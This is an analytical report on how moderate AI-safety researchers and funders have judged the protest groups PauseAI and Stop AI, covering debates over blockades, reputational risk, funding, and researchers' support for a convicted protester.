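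Stop AI has not entirely ruled out reconciling with Kirchner either. In her plea to him at the press conference, Kaufmyn said they could all learn from past mistakes and "go forward in unity". She may just have been trying to reach a missing friend. But the group had disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms" seven months earlier, and PauseAI US would be very unlikely to make him the same offer.

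## How incrementalists judged each group

Incrementalists had a stake in how PauseAI and Stop AI behaved, because outsiders might judge everyone who works on AI safety by what protesters do. Their published opinions fall roughly into four positions. Some think that any protest group damages the field's reputation. Others accept PauseAI but not Stop AI. Others think that a successful cause needs both radicals and moderates. A few have publicly supported the people who blocked OpenAI's door.

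No known poll has asked incrementalists about either group, so how many hold each view is unknown. Most of the evidence comes from essays and from comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. People with strong opinions are more likely to write there, and those who work for AI companies or governments may keep quiet. The term "incrementalist" is also loose, since some of the researchers and lobbyists it covers want a halt themselves but pursue it by less confrontational means.

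### An early argument about blockades

*Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum probably from 2023, proposed that campaigners copy the British climate movement. It suggested tactics ranging from pickets and slow marches to roadblocks, office occupations and sabotage of computing equipment. When a commenter linked to a LessWrong discussion of a week-long picket near OpenAI, the writer was surprised at how unpopular even that idea was.

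The commenter's main objection was the "unilateralist's curse". If many people can each take a risky step alone, somebody will probably take it even when most of them think it harmful, because only the most optimistic person has to decide to act. Suppose 20 people are considering a blockade that would do harm, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding it would help. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

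The commenter warned that blockading OpenAI's offices, for example, might turn the company's engineers against safety work, polarise the debate, or make research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) look crazy. The commenter advised anyone tempted to try it to consult a larger group first and listen to the objections.

Stop AI began in much this way, when two people went ahead with blockades that PauseAI's leaders had refused to allow. The curse is a reason to take other people's doubts seriously, but it doesn't prove that the two were wrong, and it has less force if most of the group shares the same mistake. If Elmore had deferred to LessWrong users who disliked pickets, she might never have started PauseAI US.

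The writer asked whether the same objection applied to protests against fossil fuel companies. The commenter thought it applied less, because experts agree that carbon emissions are harmful but not that AI threatens extinction. Climate protests were also so common that one more was unlikely to affect how people saw the whole cause. Clumsy climate policies often still cut emissions, while a clumsy AI policy might not make anyone safer. People have now been protesting outside AI companies for more than three years, so the concern about shaping how people see the cause has weakened more than the concern about clumsy policy.

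### Leicht's case against a popular movement

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), by the policy writer Anton Leicht, makes the fullest argument that protest harms AI safety. Leicht objected to building a popular movement at all, and he named PauseAI but not Stop AI. His argument applies at least as strongly to Stop AI, whose members were already awaiting trial.

Leicht's best-known complaint is that a movement exposes serious policy organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". Few people outside a small expert audience know much about AI safety, so protests are likely to shape what everyone else thinks it is. Opponents could then use the protesters' mistakes against policy organisations, especially if the two shared funders. Leicht pointed out that the field had already suffered from its links to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and effective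 altruism donor convicted of fraud. He thought visible protests tended to get even more coverage than those links. This seems wrong for Stop AI at least, since only one news outlet came to its press conference at the start of Kaufmyn's trial.

Leicht also worried about astroturfing, or passing off an organised campaign as spontaneous public feeling. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thinks populists such as Steve Bannon had convinced them that ordinary voters opposed it. If AI safety groups had organised that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it. He argued that politicians care about the much larger public mood that an anti-AI movement might reveal, not the 5,000 votes in the movement itself. He conceded that PauseAI had played too small a part in this fight to discredit the opposition.

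His other objection is that a movement needs a simple, fixed demand, while useful AI policy changes with the technology. Leicht wrote that a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a training limit of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, would already be unworkable. Stop AI's *Proposal* starts from that same training limit. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and adjust their demands, but nobody can measure whether the risk of extinction is falling. Leicht therefore expected an AI movement to drift towards more popular complaints about corporations, jobs or the environment.

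The prediction about drift has proved fairly accurate. Stop AI's organisers now talk about surveillance and job losses, and several speakers at PauseAI's London march had concerns other than extinction. PauseAI is aware of the danger of drift, and its global body can revoke a chapter's right to use the name.

The evidence on guilt by association is less clear. Two months after Leicht's essay, OpenAI locked down its offices over the threat attributed to Kirchner, and some people in Silicon Valley later blamed AI's critics in general for the attack on Altman's home. But no report identifies a policy organisation that lost a vote or a meeting because of either event.

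Astroturfing is the weakest charge against these two groups. PauseAI's $600,000 over three years would be very little money for faking a worldwide movement, and Stop AI struggles to gather 20 people. Leicht was also thinking of newer, better-backed efforts. He was concerned that MATS, a respected programme that trains people for AI safety careers, had begun steering talent into movement-building.

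He advised funders to dissociate themselves from such efforts "very clearly". He accepted that radical activists can help moderates, but only if the public sees the two as clearly distinct. He thought this very unlikely if the AI safety field had created the movement itself. He preferred narrow groups such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation about child sexual abuse material.

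### Replies to Leicht

John Sherman, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, replied under the essay that a small group in San Francisco had no right to decide who talks about a danger to everyone's families. Leicht answered that he welcomed people who got involved on their own, and objected only to strategists who tried to create that involvement. The distinction makes sense but is hard to apply, because grassroots movements usually have organisers. Elmore, the organiser at PauseAI US, came from the AI safety community, but the group's volunteers chose to join.

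Another reader doubted that changing demands would weaken a populist movement, pointing to the coalition behind Brexit, which had re-formed within a decade under the same leader and around similar grievances. The reader thought a movement to pause AI might also keep expanding its goals and blame elites for each failure, but admitted that this rarely produces good policy. Doing so would help PauseAI survive without making it more useful to incrementalists.

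In April 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the movement was too insular, which is almost the opposite of Leicht's complaint. One sign at a small protest in San Francisco read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a joke that depends on knowing what chips AI companies use. If insularity is the problem, policy organisations that avoid the public will make it worse.

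### Objections to PauseAI's manner

PauseAI obeys the law, but some people who share its goal still think it does harm. *Don't associate AI safety with activism*, a post on LessWrong, calls its members "good, thoughtful people" but urges them to change almost everything they do. It says the public associates activists with attacks on artworks, blocked roads and lies about opponents, and that activists now have an "aura of low-key evil". The writer accepts that PauseAI does none of these things, but objects that its slogans and protests make it look like groups that do.

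The post cites no poll and gives no example of anyone PauseAI has put off. One commenter replied that the claim was important if true, but the argument was too shallow to change anybody's mind. Research on other movements suggests that people can dislike one group's tactics and think better of a milder group. If the writer is right about the public, though, Stop AI has a bigger problem than PauseAI, because it actually blocked an entrance.

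Other critics worry about how activism affects activists. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, credited climate activists with getting money into renewable energy. He thought alignment research was much harder to speed up, because progress is difficult to measure and money is less of a bottleneck. AI safety might therefore lose more than it gained if it gave up some of its culture of careful thinking to succeed at activism.

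*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a 2026 post, claims that activism tends to encourage hostility because dramatic stories about enemies attract attention. The post relies largely on private conversations. Its public example is a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk who leads neither PauseAI nor Stop AI. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI evaluation, told Transformer that an alliance with the wider anti-AI movement would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstood the situation, and gave arguments over data centres' water use as an example.

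PauseAI's February 2024 protest with Kirchner also led to a dispute about accuracy. By Elmore's account, she mistakenly said in her press release that OpenAI had changed its charter, the document setting out its principles, when it had only changed its usage policy. She corrected the error and told protesters, but one attendee thought she should have done more and accused her of misleading people. He also wanted the effective altruism community to have a way to restrain unilateral protests.

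Elmore replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that PauseAI US did not need the community's approval. She accused people in the community of lacking courage and of caring too much about their standing with AI companies. A former OpenAI employee agreed that the companies had made it uncool to talk about the danger. Others sympathised with the complaint but doubted that shouting at people would persuade them.

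In the same discussion, one participant raised a more substantive objection to PauseAI, citing the researcher Carl Shulman, who had not signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Shulman thought a pause would do more good later, when systems were more dangerous, and that asking too early could use up political support. Elmore said Shulman had since told her that he was objecting to a unilateral pause, which PauseAI does not advocate. She also thought nobody could reliably time a political demand, and expected a pause to become more popular as people became more familiar with the idea. An incrementalist could agree with Shulman and still have no objection to protests.

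### Accepting PauseAI but not Stop AI

Few incrementalists have directly compared the two groups, so the best evidence of their views is whom they have worked with or funded. One favourable account of PauseAI US comes from someone who attended PauseCon, its 2026 conference in Washington, in a personal capacity. The attendee had worked on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the danger of superintelligence.

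The attendee disagreed with PauseAI US less than arguments online had led them to expect. The lobbying workshop taught volunteers to be polite, obey the law scrupulously and ask for an international treaty. They could also ask for a more modest bill on evaluating AI risks, sponsored by a senator from each party. PauseAI US arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least 60 people. The attendee thought the meetings were hard to judge but probably useful, and was less comfortable with Elmore's call for "moralizing, confrontational advocacy".

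The attendee's account is good evidence that PauseAI US can be more measured in person than its online reputation suggests. It is weaker evidence of incrementalists' views, since the attendee already supported halting the race to superintelligence. One reader of the account objected strongly to PauseAI US's cautious attitude to technical safety research. The reader argued that if a global pause is unlikely, researchers urgently need to work on alignment, and it makes little sense to treat that work with suspicion.

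Connor Leahy, the American executive director of ControlAI, also spoke at PauseCon. ControlAI is an advocacy group that briefs lawmakers and does not organise demonstrations. Leahy advised volunteers to say "multilateral agreement" instead of "treaty", because a treaty needs the Senate's approval. ControlAI wants superintelligence banned, so its aims are not incrementalist, but his visit shows that a professional lobbyist was willing to appear with PauseAI US. No report describes him appearing with Stop AI.

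Funders have been more cautious. The Future of Life Institute, which Fortune names as PauseAI's largest funder, wanted a pause before PauseAI existed, so its support does not show that incrementalists changed their minds. In 2024 Elmore complained that influential people in effective altruism were turning down her grant applications because they disliked protests, though they may have had other reasons. PauseAI said in its 2026 funding appeal that it had enough money until October.

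The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety over the past decade, far more than PauseAI's $600,000. Advocates have recently started trying to reach the public, often through online video. ControlAI's own YouTube videos had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a popular creator had 1.6 million. A campaign like that reaches a large audience without anyone protesting outside an office, so it avoids much of the risk that worried Leicht.

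Although PauseAI stays within the law, some people who commented on its appeal still had objections. One reader said it was impossible to judge PauseAI Global without considering what PauseAI US had done, and asked for more openness about their shared history. A PauseAI employee promised to say more later, and the reader complained that the answer sounded like customer service. Elsewhere on the forum, someone thought Elmore had good intentions but strongly disagreed with her online statements and way of arguing. By September PauseAI had withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, so incrementalists willing to support "PauseAI" had to choose between the two organizations.

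### Tolerating a radical fringe

In one forum discussion, a commenter thought PauseAI was mistaken because a pause on larger training runs would push researchers to get more capability out of less computing power, which might make dangerous systems cheaper to build and harder to regulate. The commenter still wanted activists to exist, and argued that successful nonviolent movements had always had a more militant fringe that they disowned.

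The argument is that the authorities lose nothing by ignoring a movement that never upsets anyone. But if a militant group is competing for the same supporters, ignoring the moderates may strengthen the militants, so compromise becomes more attractive. The commenter planned to stay on the "sensible" side and keep a distance from activists, but did not want them to disappear.

The commenter had contrasted Gandhi and Martin Luther King with rebels who embraced direct action. Another reader pointed out that King had used the term "direct action" in defending his own methods, which included marches that obstructed streets and sit-ins that obstructed private businesses. The commenter accepted the correction and redefined the fringe as people willing to use violence or destroy property.

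The correction makes Stop AI easier to defend. If King is the model of a moderate, then moderates can obstruct businesses, and Stop AI's blockades need not count as a fringe tactic. But the correction also makes the original argument harder to use, because the pressure on the authorities then comes from the threat of violence or destruction, which both PauseAI and Stop AI reject. A small group that only blocks doors gives governments much less reason to make a deal with anyone else than such a threat would.

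### Stop AI's attacks on potential allies

Stop AI has attacked incrementalists, which has made it harder for them to support the group. At the Effective Altruism Global conference in February 2025, a Stop AI protester called one of the speakers, Neil Buddy Shah, a murderer. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In April a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, which Transformer cites as another example of Stop AI's hostility to the field. Stop AI has also criticised Yudkowsky on social media.

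Shah was at least connected to a company that Stop AI wants to close. Bengio is harder to understand as a target, because he signed the extinction warning that Stop AI's supporters like to cite. Yudkowsky is one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence. If Stop AI had wanted respected people to vouch for it after its arrests, these would have been obvious people to ask.

The writer Émile Torres, one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters, is also a leading critic of AI safety and effective altruism. Torres appeared on the first episode of Stop AI's podcast and has called effective altruism "sort of a cult". Torres's support probably did not reassure incrementalists, though Torres joined Stop AI in condemning Kirchner's alleged violence.

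Nobody has measured how much these attacks changed opinion. They probably mattered most to people who attended the events or heard about them from colleagues, a small group but one that includes donors and researchers. Others besides Stop AI have criticised incrementalists. Elmore has called them cowardly, and ControlAI devotes more than 500 words of its strategy to criticising Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving. But people can read and answer those criticisms, whereas shouting at a speaker stops the conversation.

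### The Center for AI Safety and John Sherman

In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired Sherman, the podcast host who argued with Leicht, as its director of public engagement. Transformer reports that the centre quickly parted ways with him after it emerged that he had once said the "proper reaction" to AI risk was to burn down AI laboratories. That November he launched a new organisation to tell the public about extinction risk.

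The centre, an established organisation, acted quickly to protect its reputation, roughly as Leicht would have advised. It had hired Sherman to reach the public, so the case does not show that it opposed protest or public campaigning. Sherman had talked about arson, which PauseAI and Stop AI would both condemn, so the centre's response was not a judgement on blockades either.

### What Russell and Krueger supported

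Stuart Russell, who testified for Kaufmyn, and David Krueger are the best-known AI researchers to have publicly supported her. An expert witness's job is to explain a subject to the jury, so Russell's testimony did not mean that he approved of the blockade. When he later said that Kaufmyn "stood up for her beliefs", he praised her courage without saying that blocking the door was right.

IBTimes UK reports that Russell thought Kaufmyn's behaviour less unreasonable than letting private companies create substantial risks for their own gain, and that he wanted rigorous safety guarantees for increasingly capable AI. His comparison comes close to excusing the blockade but does not, since a person can find Kaufmyn more reasonable than OpenAI and still disapprove of what she did. IBTimes UK also cautions that researchers who share her position do not necessarily endorse her tactics.

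Krueger went further at Stop AI's press conference before the trial, where he urged people to take direct, nonviolent action against AI immediately, according to Gazetteer SF. He said the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Direct action can be lawful, and the article does not quote him recommending blockades. But he was speaking at an event for a woman about to stand trial for a blockade, and his listeners could reasonably have thought he was including blockades. He later compared Kaufmyn with Rosa Parks, which also suggests that he saw her conviction as something to admire.

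By then Krueger was no longer a typical incrementalist. In 2025 he had founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to inform the public about AI's risks and organise people to confront them. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI told Gazetteer SF that Evitable was loosely affiliated with her group. Her description suggests that Krueger's support went beyond sympathy for one defendant, though there are no reports that Evitable has organised or funded a blockade.

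Many more researchers share Kaufmyn's fear than have defended her actions. Around the time she went to jail, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a letter warning of a "real risk" that AI could advance beyond humanity's ability to understand or control it. Kaufmyn felt vindicated as prominent people began to raise similar concerns. Reports of the letter do not mention blockades, and people who still work at those laboratories evidently do not think they should block their colleagues from entering.

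Leahy was the next guest on Democracy Now! after it broadcast Kaufmyn's call from jail. The presenters did not ask him about the blockade, and he did not bring it up. He called for governments to make creating superintelligence a crime, much as they forbid private companies from building nuclear bombs. He told viewers that the best thing they could do was contact their lawmakers.
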